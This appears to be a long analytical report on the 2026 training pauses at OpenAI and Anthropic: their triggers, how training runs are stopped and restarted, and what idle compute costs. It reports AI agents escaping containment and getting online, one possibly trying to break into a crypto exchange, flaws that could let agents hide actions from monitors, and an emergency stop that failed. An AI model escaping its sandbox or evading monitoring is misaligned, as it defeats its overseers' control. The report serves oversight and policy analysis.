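OpenAI's second halt followed another incident on September 20, about a month after it announced its new safeguards. This time the company stopped training and evaluations, and stopped running its most capable models with tools, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Micah Carroll, who leads OpenAI's preparations for AI that improves itself, described a wider halt, writing that "all inference for our most capable models remains stopped" until the company had strengthened its systems (quoted in Kahn). In the summer, by contrast, OpenAI had let some Astra tests continue. Its existing products again stayed on sale.

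OpenAI resumed training on October 1, so the halt lasted 11 days if it began with the incident and about six if it began when OpenAI disclosed the incident. Condon reports that OpenAI decided to stop on September 25, the day of the disclosure, but Carroll's word "remains" suggests that inference had stopped earlier.

OpenAI would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap in its controls and doing more red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. It told Condon that it would restart "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to "hit pause" again as AI develops. To test its defenses, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. BNN Bloomberg reported that the agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before it resumed. One was in Brotli, a widely used data-compression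 tool that was later updated. When OpenAI restarted RL and internal use of its most advanced models, it barred internet access during frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

OpenAI lost time and also the model involved in the incident, which it decided not to resume training. It planned a new run with better alignment training instead. The size of the abandoned run isn't known, so it could have been a serious loss or a small experiment. The automatic stop had failed during the incident, so a person had to end the run by hand.

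### Anthropic's delayed start

In November, Anthropic delayed pretraining by at least six weeks, until January. No incident had compelled it to do so. Amodei presented the company's voluntary actions as first steps toward following the legislation he was proposing. The security of Anthropic's model weights was another reason for the delay.

Delaying a pretraining run delays the model it would have produced, but doesn't by itself stop the company from doing RL on models it has already pretrained or selling what it has. In early December the wait still had weeks to go, so it was too soon to know whether Anthropic would start the run in January or wait longer.

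This was the only one of the four pauses with a minimum length stated while it was under way, so outsiders can check whether the company kept its word. However, the company could meet that minimum without improving anything. The cost is also hard to estimate. Amodei wrote that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission, but that claim covers the company's whole history, not this pause alone.

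| | OpenAI, summer | Anthropic, summer | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Attack on Hugging Face; evidence about Astra | Incidents reported on July 30 and August 4 | Incident on September 20 | No incident |
| What stopped | RL on latest models meant for release; some other research | Higher-risk RL environments; some hacking tests | Training, tests and tool use with the most capable models | Start of pretraining |
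| What carried on | Products, smaller training runs, other research | Products, other RL | Products | Products, work on existing models |
| Length | Two weeks for RL; longer for some jobs and the largest run | Several weeks; longer for some environments | Up to 11 days | At least six weeks |
| Condition for resuming | Better security and monitoring; more evidence of alignment for the largest run | New monitoring tool or human review | Confirmed fix and more red-teaming | Start planned for January |
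| Known cost | "Great cost and delays"; monitoring at about 20% of monitored inference | No figure | One abandoned run | At least six weeks' delay |

### How much the companies gave up

OpenAI's two halts, one of two weeks and one of 11 days, were far shorter than the years-long pauses that some people want, but they came close together. They took up as many as 25 of the 73 days from July 20 to October 1, or about a third. The halts covered somewhat different work, so OpenAI didn't lose a third of its frontier research. Still, a company racing its rivals from week to week would notice an interruption of that size.

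None of the four pauses took a product away from customers. OpenAI held back Astra but was about to release it by early September, according to the blog post *Anthropic has some alignment problems*. The post also says that Fable 5.1 had probably finished training well before its release, and that Anthropic had no reason to hold it back unless new problems emerged. If so, a company that had halted training could still sell a new model, because much of the work on a model is done long before its release. The companies mainly gave up research time, which may reduce their later sales, and didn't show that they would give up existing income. Nolan observed that the two firms appeared to be competing to look the most attentive to safety without slowing so much that customers would leave for a more capable rival.

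Three of the pauses also came after something had gone wrong, whereas the companies' written policies are supposed to make them stop when tests show danger, before anyone gets hurt. An accident makes the decision easier because the evidence is no longer ambiguous and carrying on has its own costs, since another breach could bring lawsuits or new laws. TechSpot reported that the Hugging Face attack alone had led to a Senate investigation. In the terms of the earlier worked example, an accident raises the estimated chance of danger and reduces the net cost of pausing. A company that pauses after an accident might still carry on after a worrying but disputed test result.

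Nolan quotes a similar complaint from Roon, a popular AI commentator whom many believe to be an OpenAI researcher. Roon suggested that the pauses might be a success for the staff of several AI companies who had signed a letter about slowing down, but he wanted the next pause to come "proactively", before models got out of control.

Parts of OpenAI's summer pause already fit that description. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI restricted work on it because of what it might be able to do. Fortune noted that OpenAI's policy for Critical models had committed the company to pausing development. OpenAI paused only in part, since Astra work that met the stricter security standard could continue, but even a partial pause counts against the view that developers always abandon such promises. The Astra restrictions are probably a better test of OpenAI's written commitments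 than the more widely reported two-week halt.

Anthropic had taken its own precaution in April by freezing changes to its RL environments for about a month. New environments were arriving faster than the company could check them, and it had discovered that some runs were accidentally training on the model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide what it was thinking. During the freeze, staff flagged problems in more than 10 percent of the environments in use and reinstated those environments only after fixing them. Freezing changes was less disruptive than halting training, but Anthropic did it before the summer's incidents, when it was under less pressure to show it was being careful.

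Whether these halts count as "pausing" depends partly on what the word means. *Anthropic has some alignment problems* describes the summer halts as "nothing like the PauseAI standard", referring to the campaign group PauseAI, which wants something far broader and longer. The post still calls them "substantial pausing", because each company put particular work that it couldn't trust on hold until precautions were in place. It also says that Anthropic's RL halt was plausibly a lot more expensive than its break from hacking tests. Mills and Sabin write, "But neither is stopping." Both descriptions are accurate, since the companies stopped real work but kept developing stronger models overall.

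Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, judged the August pause by another standard. She argued that pacing means companies giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety requirements, voluntarily or not, rather than waiting for a fixed period. By that standard, whether 11 days is enough depends on the problem. But Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), which reported her argument, cautioned that nothing guarantees OpenAI or Anthropic will take enough time. The September incident supports that caution. After spending two weeks improving its controls, OpenAI resumed training, then found another gap and had to stop again. Its willingness to stop a second time is reassuring, but the need to do so suggests that the first pause ended too early or missed something important.

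### Would they have stopped anyway?

A sceptic can accept every date in the table and still doubt that the company paused for safety. Developers have to study the results of one training run, prepare data and wait for computers before they start the next. A company could describe this ordinary gap as a pause without delaying any work.

This explanation doesn't account for the interrupted work very well. OpenAI halted jobs that were already running, then checked and changed them one at a time, which seems unlikely if the fortnight was already quiet. Its September halt also stopped evaluations and internal use. The explanation fits delayed starts much better. If engineers weren't ready to begin OpenAI's largest RL run in August, or Anthropic's pretraining in November, postponing the work for safety reasons would have caused little extra delay. No public evidence shows that either company was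 unready, but outsiders can't rule it out.

Publicity is another possible motive, but it probably explains more about how the companies presented the pauses than why they stopped. OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public when they disclosed their summer halts, and both had reason to look responsible after the incidents. Both now favor the word "pacing", which makes an emergency repair sound planned. But a company that wanted attention for a pause would usually announce it at the start, and both companies described their summer halts to RL after much or all of the halt was over. OpenAI's September halt was also poor advertising, because the company admitted at the same time that the safeguards it had announced in August were not enough.

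The third suspicion is that a developer used safety as a respectable reason to end a run that was going badly. OpenAI's decision to abandon a model in September fits this suspicion, because if the model had been disappointing, OpenAI would have had reason to start again anyway. Poor results might have made that model easier to discard, but they don't explain why OpenAI also stopped work on its other most capable models. OpenAI also reported a specific incident within five days and set out what it had to fix before resuming.

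OpenAI's September pause is therefore the hardest to dismiss, even though it was probably the shortest, because it interrupted active work across several kinds of research and the company lost a run. Anthropic's November delay is much closer to the kind of pause that safety policies are meant to produce, because the company chose it without an accident prompting it. But a delayed start is also much easier to fake, so a developer that wants credit for one has to show that it could have begun earlier and wanted to.

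### What outsiders could check

Outsiders learned about the pauses almost entirely from the companies. Outsiders can sometimes detect a model's misbehavior themselves, because it leaves traces on other people's computers. For instance, the research firm Transluce found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to break into a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20, according to Kahn. A halted training run leaves no comparable trace, so when OpenAI resumed training on October 1 and didn't announce it until October 23, the public had little way to tell during those three weeks whether training was still paused.

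Checking whether the condition for resuming has been met is harder still. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its working safeguards, but BNN Bloomberg reported that the two groups had not verified the fixes. The review was separate from the September pause, so it doesn't show that OpenAI restarted too soon, but it does show that outside experts who find a weakness may still have to rely on the company's statement that it has been fixed.

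Anthropic said in August that it planned to work with METR on an independent review of its incidents. But a review of what went wrong may reveal little about the pause that followed. To judge the pause, a reviewer would need to know which environments stopped, when they restarted, and whether staff had met the conditions for reopening each one. A record that someone had approved an environment wouldn't be enough, since Anthropic admitted that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty environments as false alarms.

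Evaluators who work inside a company could check much more. In an essay published in the fall, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators "employee-like access", and they had begun work by November. They missed the summer halt but were there for the pretraining delay. With access to job records, they could see whether chips had stopped training a model or had moved to a similar run under another name. They could also ask engineers whether the new run had been ready to start.

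Even evaluators would need a plan written before the company decided to wait. Without one, they could confirm that pretraining didn't begin in November, but not that it would otherwise have begun then. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the summer's changes were a good first step, but that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" in place of ad hoc decisions. For a delayed start, the company would have to give evaluators the planned start date and the safety conditions in advance, so that they could later tell whether those conditions had delayed the run or it simply hadn't been due to start.

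## Stopping and restarting a training run

Computers in large training runs break down several times a day, so developers had to learn to stop and restart runs long before anyone paused one for safety. Pausing a pretraining run uses the same methods and loses very little work. Stopping is harder when the model in training is acting on other computers, and in September 2026 an automatic stop at OpenAI failed when the company needed it.

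### From the order to the restart

When a machine breaks, software detects the fault and ends the job, but a safety stop needs a decision by a person or an automated monitor. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. Once a monitor or staff member marks a job as stopped, the inference software refuses the job's next request for output, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report. Stopping can take up to 35 seconds because the software briefly reuses earlier permissions, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate this delay.

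If Control Room fails, is switched off or is tampered with, the software refuses every request until Control Room is working again. This is the safer design, but a fault in this one system could halt all of OpenAI's frontier research. By November 10, Control Room covered all of that research, and OpenAI was extending it to other jobs.

Cutting off a model's output stops RL, because the training software has no new attempts to score. Pretraining doesn't use such attempts, so engineers have to end the training job itself to stop it.

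If engineers have a few minutes' warning, they can save a new checkpoint and lose almost nothing. In an emergency they cut the run off and return to the last checkpoint. A checkpoint needs more than the weights:

| Contents | Purpose | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | They make up the model | There is nothing to resume |
| Optimizer state | Running averages of recent corrections, which help set the size of the next ones | Training may become unstable or lose ground for a while |
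| Position in the data | Shows which text the model has already processed | The run repeats some text or skips it |
| Random-number state | Determines choices such as the order of the data | The run can continue, but not exactly as it would have |

Engineers also need the step count, the settings and the version of the code. A full checkpoint is much larger than the finished model. In a common arrangement, the working copy of each weight takes two bytes, while a more precise copy and two running averages take another 12. A model with 400 billion weights would need 0.8 terabytes to run but 5.6 to resume training properly. A company that kept only the smaller file could still sell the model, but it couldn't resume the run exactly where it stopped.

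Once the run has stopped, its chips are free for other jobs. OpenAI's August restrictions on Astra show how quickly a developer can reassign them. In the week after August 7, chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent, while those allocated to other models rose by 17.2 percent, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. The increase offset about 85 percent of the drop. These figures imply that Astra-class work had been using about a quarter of the chips in the analysis, and that the total in use fell by only about 2 percent. Reassigning chips keeps them from sitting idle, but to restart the paused run, the developer has to take them back from teams that have started using them.

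To restart, engineers test the chips, load the checkpoint and divide it among the machines, whose number may have changed. They then watch the loss, a measure of the model's prediction errors, which should continue along its earlier curve. A jump suggests a damaged file, a missing piece of the checkpoint or a change in the code. For a stricter check, they can repeat some steps from before the stop and compare the results with the originals.

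The systems that support a training run can also cause problems when it restarts. In one OpenAI outage, a protective mechanism had paused some of the software that assigns computers to models. Other software kept queuing changes based on out-of-date information, and when the pause ended, all of them took effect at once. Customers had degraded service for about 30 minutes, according to OpenAI's write-up. That incident involved models in use, but a training cluster could have the same problem if nobody clears old instructions before restarting it.

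### Stops are routine

Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions during 54 days of pretraining on up to 16,384 chips. Meta had planned 47 of them, for maintenance or for changes to the settings or data. The other 419, about one every three hours, were unexpected, and most came from confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Useful training still took up more than 90 percent of the time, and the run needed substantial manual intervention only three times.

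Larger runs stop more often, because a fault in one chip can halt all the others. Kokolis and colleagues at Meta, in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2025), projected from failure records that a job on 131,072 chips would fail about every 14 minutes. Salpekar and colleagues, also at Meta, reported in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) that with conventional methods on about 100,000 chips, each recovery took about 10 minutes and only 44 percent of the time went to useful training. Their new method lets most of the chips keep training while a failed group recovers, which cut the delay to three minutes and raised the useful share to 80 percent.

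The average time lost per stop is:

time lost = (interval between checkpoints ÷ 2) + time to restart

A breakdown loses half an interval's work on average, because it is equally likely at any point between two checkpoints. Saving more often reduces this loss, but each save takes time. In 1974, the computer scientist John Young published a formula for the best interval, which is roughly √(2 × time to save × average time between failures). If a save holds up training for 16 seconds and the run fails every three hours, the best interval is about 10 minutes.

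Suppose a run on 16,000 chips saves its progress every 10 minutes and takes 10 minutes to restart. An unexpected stop then loses 5 minutes of unsaved work on average, plus the 10 minutes to restart. Those 15 minutes come to 4,000 chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip working for an hour). Eight such stops a day would take up two hours, or about 8 percent of the time, which is in line with Meta's record.

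A two-week pause on the same cluster would take 5.4 million chip-hours away from the run. The work lost in stopping and restarting would add less than 0.1% to that. Lost work is therefore a poor reason to refuse to pause pretraining, and the cost of idle machines matters far more.

### Live agents and linked jobs

An RL run may have thousands of agents partway through their tasks, each with open files, running programs and perhaps an unfinished exchange with an outside service. An ordinary checkpoint records the model but not all of this activity. For planned maintenance, engineers can stop assigning new tasks and wait for the agents to finish. In a safety stop, they can't let the agents continue, so they must either discard the unfinished attempts or freeze the agents' sandboxes for later study.

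Discarding a few hours of attempts sets training back only slightly. Going back to a checkpoint restores the model, but it can't undo what the agents have done elsewhere, such as deleting files on another computer. A program that an agent started may also keep running after the model's output stops, so engineers may need to shut down the sandboxes and cut their network connections as well.

Stopping everything is simpler than working out which jobs are dangerous. On July 20, OpenAI shut down the whole service that ran its training jobs in containers (isolated software packages), The Next Web reported. That was quick, but it halted harmless work until OpenAI had reviewed each job. A selective stop like Anthropic's summer halt avoids this by closing only some training environments, but the model then continues learning from a different mix of tasks. Reopening the environments later doesn't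 produce quite the same model as an uninterrupted run.

Jobs on a shared cluster also depend on one another. One model may score another's attempts, while separate jobs prepare data or test each new checkpoint. If engineers stop only one job, the others may sit idle or keep using faulty results. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out guidelines for the evidence a developer should have before continuing a frontier RL run. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, one guideline calls for a plan to pause all affected runs immediately if a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate that evidence. Such a plan works only if the company knows which jobs share the problem. Control Room should help, because it tracks training, tests and data processing in one place.

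### The sudden fall in power demand

In a synchronized run, all the chips work through each step together, so their demand for electricity falls together when the run stops. If 100,000 chips each dropped from 1,000 watts to 300, for example, demand would fall by 70 megawatts almost at once. Meta's Llama 3 paper mentions swings of tens of megawatts when an entire job starts or shuts down, and says they stretch the limits of the power grid.

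Power demand also swings during normal training. Chips draw a lot of power while they calculate and much less while they exchange results. In *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025), Choukse and colleagues from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia warn that these repeated swings could damage grid equipment if they occur at certain critical frequencies. The paper considers three remedies. Software can give chips extra calculations when demand would otherwise fall, the chips can limit how fast their power use changes, or batteries can absorb the swings.

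These remedies let engineers stop a model immediately while the data center's power demand falls more gradually. The chips can do meaningless arithmetic for a short time, which wastes some electricity but doesn't train the model further. Crashes also cause sudden drops in demand, so a data center that can't handle an emergency stop isn't ready for ordinary training either. The risk from a sudden drop is a good reason to design the shutdown carefully, but it doesn't justify continuing a dangerous run.

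### The automatic stop that failed

In August, OpenAI set a target of issuing a top-priority alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. Staff then had another 30 minutes to clear the alert, so an hour could pass before the job stopped even if everyone met these targets.

On September 20, the alert went off about 12 minutes after the unauthorized activity began, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later, according to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026). The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. If this was a highest-priority alert, staff were expected to pause the run about two hours earlier than they did.

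Detection was therefore not the main problem. Acknowledging an alert shows that someone has seen it, not that the run has stopped, and a person who expects software to end the run may see no need to do it by hand. The guidelines that OpenAI published eight days later would reportedly pause training automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. That rule alone wouldn't have helped in September, because someone did acknowledge the alert. A safer rule would pause training unless someone confirms in time that the alarm was false or that the run has already stopped.

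Control Room deals with part of this problem by letting the monitoring system pause a job directly. But its 35 seconds start at the decision to stop, so they exclude the time spent noticing a problem and deciding what to do, which could be far longer under the August rules.

Developers have to recover from crashes every few hours because of hardware faults, but they get no such practice at emergency stops, so a fault in the stop mechanism can go unnoticed until a real emergency. Testing each part separately isn't enough, because even when the detector works and the staff respond, as both did in September, the run can still continue if the last step fails.

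The remedy is to rehearse the whole sequence on a real run, from a test alert to confirmation that the model's output has ended. The unplanned stop in the earlier example lost 15 minutes, so a monthly drill would take up about 0.03 percent of the run's time. Outside evaluators could also time and record these drills. Stan reported that two days before the failure, California's governor had signed an order telling state officials to advance a "kill switch" for frontier models and check regularly that it works. A company that has paused after such a failure still needs evidence that its automatic stop will work next time.

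### When the old run is no longer worth finishing

A checkpoint doesn't degrade during a pause, but engineers update the shared code and replace machines, and new software may not load an old run correctly. Improvements made during a pause can also make restarting harder. OpenAI's summer security work, for example, removed some shared services and required stronger isolation for jobs that run untrusted code, so a job built for the old system might need changes before it could restart. To make restarting easier after a long pause, a developer can store the old software with the checkpoint and occasionally test that the run still restarts.

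The training data also becomes outdated during a pause. After a year, it will not cover that year's events unless the developer adds newer text, and RL tasks may rely on websites or programs that have since changed. The developer can usually fix these problems, but the fixes move the resumed run further from the original plan.

Better training methods may be a stronger reason to abandon the old run. Suppose a developer pauses a 90-day run after 30 days, leaving 60 days of training. If researchers meanwhile find a method that reaches the same result with half the computing, a new run on the same chips would take 45 days, so starting again would be faster unless engineers could apply the new method to the partly trained model. If the method saved only 10 percent, a new run would take 81 days, and the old one would be worth finishing. A two-week pause is unlikely to make a run obsolete, but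 a year-long one easily could.

If the fault lies in the model itself, the latest checkpoint will contain it too. The formula for lost work applies only if that checkpoint is sound. Otherwise, the developer loses all the work since the last sound checkpoint, and may have trouble identifying which one that is. Anthropic lost only three days on Mythos Preview because it had a sound checkpoint to return to, whereas OpenAI abandoned its September model.

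Going back to an earlier point in a run requires old checkpoints, and storing all of them would be expensive. A 90-day run that saved 5.6 terabytes every 10 minutes would produce about 73,000 terabytes. Keeping one checkpoint a day would reduce that to about 500 terabytes, but the developer could lose up to an extra day of work when it goes back. Researchers can also experiment on old checkpoints to find out when and why a fault developed. OpenAI's guidelines call for such experiments after serious incidents, so a developer may need to keep and guard even the checkpoints of a model it has abandoned.

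How far back the developer must go depends on where the fault began. If it began in RL, the pretrained model may still be usable. If it began in pretraining and further training can't remove it, the developer has to repeat some or all of pretraining, the longest stage.

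## Paying for computers that stand idle

A developer that pauses a training run loses little finished work, but it still has to pay for the computers. Anthropic has committed to about $900 billion of future spending, most of it on computing, and OpenAI has announced contracts worth hundreds of billions. These commitments are less of an obstacle to a pause of a few weeks than their size suggests, because the developer owes the money whether or not it pauses and can usually use the computers for other work. They become a serious obstacle when a pause lasts long enough to hold back revenue.

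### What a developer owes for unused machines

Developers own some of their computers, rent others and order more years ahead. Contracts vary, but the usual terms are roughly these:

| Arrangement | What the developer owes if the machines stand idle | Ways to reduce the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters it owns | Debt payments, staff and upkeep, though it saves electricity | Rent the machines out or sell the chips |
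| Short-term cloud lease | Rent until the lease or notice period ends | Give notice, or let the lease expire |
| Take-or-pay cloud contract | The agreed minimum for the full term | Use the capacity for other work; delay or resell it if the supplier agrees |
| Chip orders and chip leases | The price on delivery, or rent for the full lease | Negotiate later delivery; resell or sublet |
| Data center built for one tenant | Rent for the full lease, often 15 years or more | Sublet, usually with the landlord's consent |

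Developers that own their computers have the most freedom. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, also owns the AI developer xAI and some very large computing sites. In a prospectus passage quoted by Willison (2026), SpaceX told investors that it could train its own Grok 5 model while renting capacity to other companies, including Anthropic. According to IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), SpaceX described the arrangement as a way to earn money from capacity it wasn't using. A developer that paused could do the same, but the most likely tenant for so many chips is another frontier developer, which might use them to train the kind of model the owner had just stopped training. Anthropic rents nearly all its computers today but plans to set up its own data centers, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026).

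Short leases make it easy to stop paying, but they cost more. Anthropic used $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026. It told investors that this capacity "currently costs significantly more" than what it buys under multi-year contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). A company that wants to be able to pause cheaply therefore has to pay the higher price even in years when it doesn't pause.

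Under most take-or-pay contracts, a customer that spends less than the minimum pays the difference. Whether a developer can pause without paying it depends on how often the supplier compares spending with the minimum. A developer could use less capacity for six weeks and catch up later at no extra cost if the supplier checks once a year, but not if it checks every month.

Chip leases can involve several companies. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a plan in which the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone would arrange about $36 billion of debt for a separate company. That company would buy Google's custom AI chips (TPUs) and lease them to Anthropic. The chip company Broadcom would protect some of the lenders against a fall in the chips' resale value. This protection matters because AI chips lose value quickly as better ones arrive, and because fewer companies are set up to use TPUs than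 Nvidia's chips.

### What Anthropic has signed

Anthropic disclosed its contracts in its S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before it sells shares to the public. The November 10, 2026 amendment lists $900.9 billion in purchase and lease commitments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of that, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045.

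The terms of the largest deals come from Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, and Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*:

| Supplier | Amount | Period | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (cloud) | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | If Google seriously breaches the contract and doesn't put it right |
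| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | If Amazon seriously breaches the contract and doesn't put it right |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | If Microsoft does the same, or for any part of the capacity it hasn't delivered |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in January and March 2027 |
| Google and others (TPU capacity) | Estimated $125–150 billion | Deliveries from 2028 to 2031 | Payments depend on what suppliers deliver and how Anthropic deploys it |

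A safety pause wouldn't release Anthropic from its cloud contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft, because a pause is Anthropic's own decision and not a breach by the supplier. Sean calculates that the minimum payments in the three contracts average about $34 billion a year, or roughly $4 billion over six weeks.

The SpaceX deal is more flexible, though less so than it used to be. In May, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported that either side could end it on 90 days' notice. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared the two companies' filings and found that the earliest date for giving notice had moved from about August 2026 to January 2027 for one agreement and March for the other. Anthropic therefore can't leave the first before early April or the second before the end of May. The rent reaches about $3.1 billion a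 month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects to happen in December. If Anthropic had decided in early December to leave both agreements as soon as it could, it would still have owed somewhere between $12 billion and $18 billion, only 10 to 15 percent of the $120.5 billion ceiling.

Giving notice makes sense only for a long pause. Because computing is scarce, a company that meant to resume in six weeks would risk losing the machines to another customer. It might do better to ask to defer its payments. According to *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic supplied 34.5 percent of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, so SpaceX would have reason to accept later payments rather than lose its largest customer.

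### Why the announced totals mislead

Headline figures for computing deals are often ceilings or estimates, and can be far larger than what a developer must pay. The ceiling on Anthropic's SpaceX deal has risen repeatedly since May, when it was about $45 billion. In September, 龙 reported a ceiling of $84.5 billion in *Anthropic与SpaceX算力协议规模曝光，最高达845亿美元较此前披露翻倍*, and it later rose to $120.5 billion. At every stage, Anthropic could have left the deal long before paying the full amount.

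Reported contract values can also differ from later figures. An earlier report put Anthropic's contract with Google at $200 billion over five years, but Anthropic's October filing gave a minimum of about $114.5 billion over a little more than seven years. Anthropic raised that minimum a week later. Zinner cautions that the two figures may not cover the same agreements. OpenAI's data center deal with Nvidia was $145 billion smaller than reported, according to an August headline in Fortune. Anthropic's table of commitments also omits the TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031, because the amount depends on deliveries that haven't happened.

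OpenAI's obligations are harder to establish because it hasn't published a prospectus. Microsoft announced in October 2025 that OpenAI had contracted to buy a further $250 billion of its cloud services. A few days later, Amazon announced a seven-year, $38 billion agreement with OpenAI. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, put its OpenAI contracts at up to $22.4 billion, and news reports valued a contract with Oracle at about $300 billion over five years. The companies may have amended any of these since. Most of the cancellation terms, which determine how much OpenAI would owe in a pause, aren't public. CoreWeave has told investors that its committed contracts are take-or-pay, so OpenAI probably couldn't escape those payments by leaving the chips unused. Oracle reports its customers' future payments only as a combined total, which doesn't show what OpenAI could cancel.

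### The bill for six idle weeks

Suppose a pause idles 100,000 AI chips for six weeks, the minimum length of the pretraining delay that Anthropic began in November. At $2.50 per chip-hour, roughly what an older Nvidia chip rented for in 2025, the rent is:

100,000 × $2.50 × 24 hours = $6 million a day, or $252 million over six weeks

Newer chips cost far more. Google agreed in June to rent about 110,000 Nvidia chips from SpaceX for $920 million a month, according to 董 in *合计700亿美元！SpaceX先后与Anthropic和谷歌签下大单，“算力租赁”ARR高达260亿美元*. That is about $11.50 per chip-hour. At this price, 100,000 chips cost $27.6 million a day, or about $1.16 billion over six weeks.

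The second figure is probably too high for a developer with long contracts. Google's payment also covers ordinary processors, memory and other parts. Either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice after December 2026, so Google may be paying extra for flexibility, as Anthropic does on its short leases. A developer's rent probably falls between the two prices.

Neither figure is the cost of the pause, however. The developer would have paid the same rent if it had carried on training. By pausing, it loses the use of the machines, so the cost depends on what else they can do:

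cost of the pause = value of the machine time wasted + cost of releasing the model later

If the developer finds equally valuable work for every machine, the first term is zero, however high the rent.

### Other work for the machines

A developer that pauses could use its idle chips to serve customers, do safety research or train smaller models. In August, OpenAI's other models used about 85 percent of the chip capacity that its restrictions on Astra freed, so it is reasonable to assume that a developer could redirect 80 percent of its idle chips.

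In the example, 20,000 chips would then stand idle, costing the developer $5.5 million a day, or $232 million over six weeks, at the higher price. This assumes the other 80,000 chips do work worth as much as the training. If their work were worth only 70 percent as much, the developer would lose another $278 million, for a total of $510 million.

Serving customers brings in money soonest, but there may not be enough customers to fill the machines. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that serving customers cost Anthropic $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026. At $11.50 an hour, that would pay for about 48,000 chips running continuously. Moving 80,000 more to customer service would nearly triple that capacity, but demand wouldn't grow that much overnight. Anthropic's business has grown since then, and its existing capacity would be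 larger than this estimate if its chips cost less than $11.50 an hour, but demand would still limit how many more chips it could use to serve customers.

The freed machines could also replace rented ones. Anthropic was short of computing in the third quarter, so it took on many expensive short-term leases. If it paused a large run, it could move work from those leases onto the idle machines and let the leases expire. Unlike most forms of redirection, this would reduce what the company pays.

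Safety research is the most natural use for the idle chips, since a pause is meant to allow more time for it. But researchers may not have enough experiments ready to occupy tens of thousands of extra chips. Some safety work, such as reviewing training environments, is limited more by people's time. A developer that expects to pause could prepare a queue of large experiments in advance.

The reason for the pause also affects how many machines stand idle. If a developer is worried about one model, it can safely use the machines for others. If it has found a hole in its security, it may have to stop nearly everything that shares the faulty system, as OpenAI did in September. Far fewer than 80 percent of the machines might then be usable until engineers repair the fault, though such pauses tend to be short.

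Redirecting computers can also defeat the purpose of a pause, because chips moved from the largest run to several medium-sized ones may still help the developer build a stronger model. A company that says it has redirected its computers should therefore disclose what it is using them for.

### The cost of a later release

A model that finishes training later usually goes on sale later. By the end of July, Anthropic was earning at a rate of more than $65 billion a year, according to 刘 (2026), in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*. If a new model would raise that revenue by 5 percent, each week of delay costs:

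$65 billion × 5% ÷ 52 = about $62 million

A six-week delay would cost $375 million, and this loss is separate from the cost of wasted machine time. The postponed run will still need its six weeks on the machines, so any time they spent idle is lost for good, and customers also get the model later.

| Cost of a six-week pause | At $2.50 per chip-hour | At $11.50 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Rent on all 100,000 chips | $252 million | $1,159 million |
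| Wasted machine time with 80% redirected to equally valuable work | $50 million | $232 million |
| Revenue lost through a later release | $375 million | $375 million |
| Total with redirection | $425 million | $607 million |

The higher total is a little more than three days of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. It is too high in one respect, because the company would save the cost of serving the sales it missed. Serving customers cost about 15 percent of revenue in the first half of the year, so the lost profit from a later release would be nearer $320 million.

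Pausing one stage of work doesn't always delay the next product by the same amount. 刘 reported that when OpenAI announced its August pause, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he still expected to release new models soon but that the pause would affect later ones. Engineers may also be able to make up time, for instance by finishing safety tests or customer tools while the run is paused.

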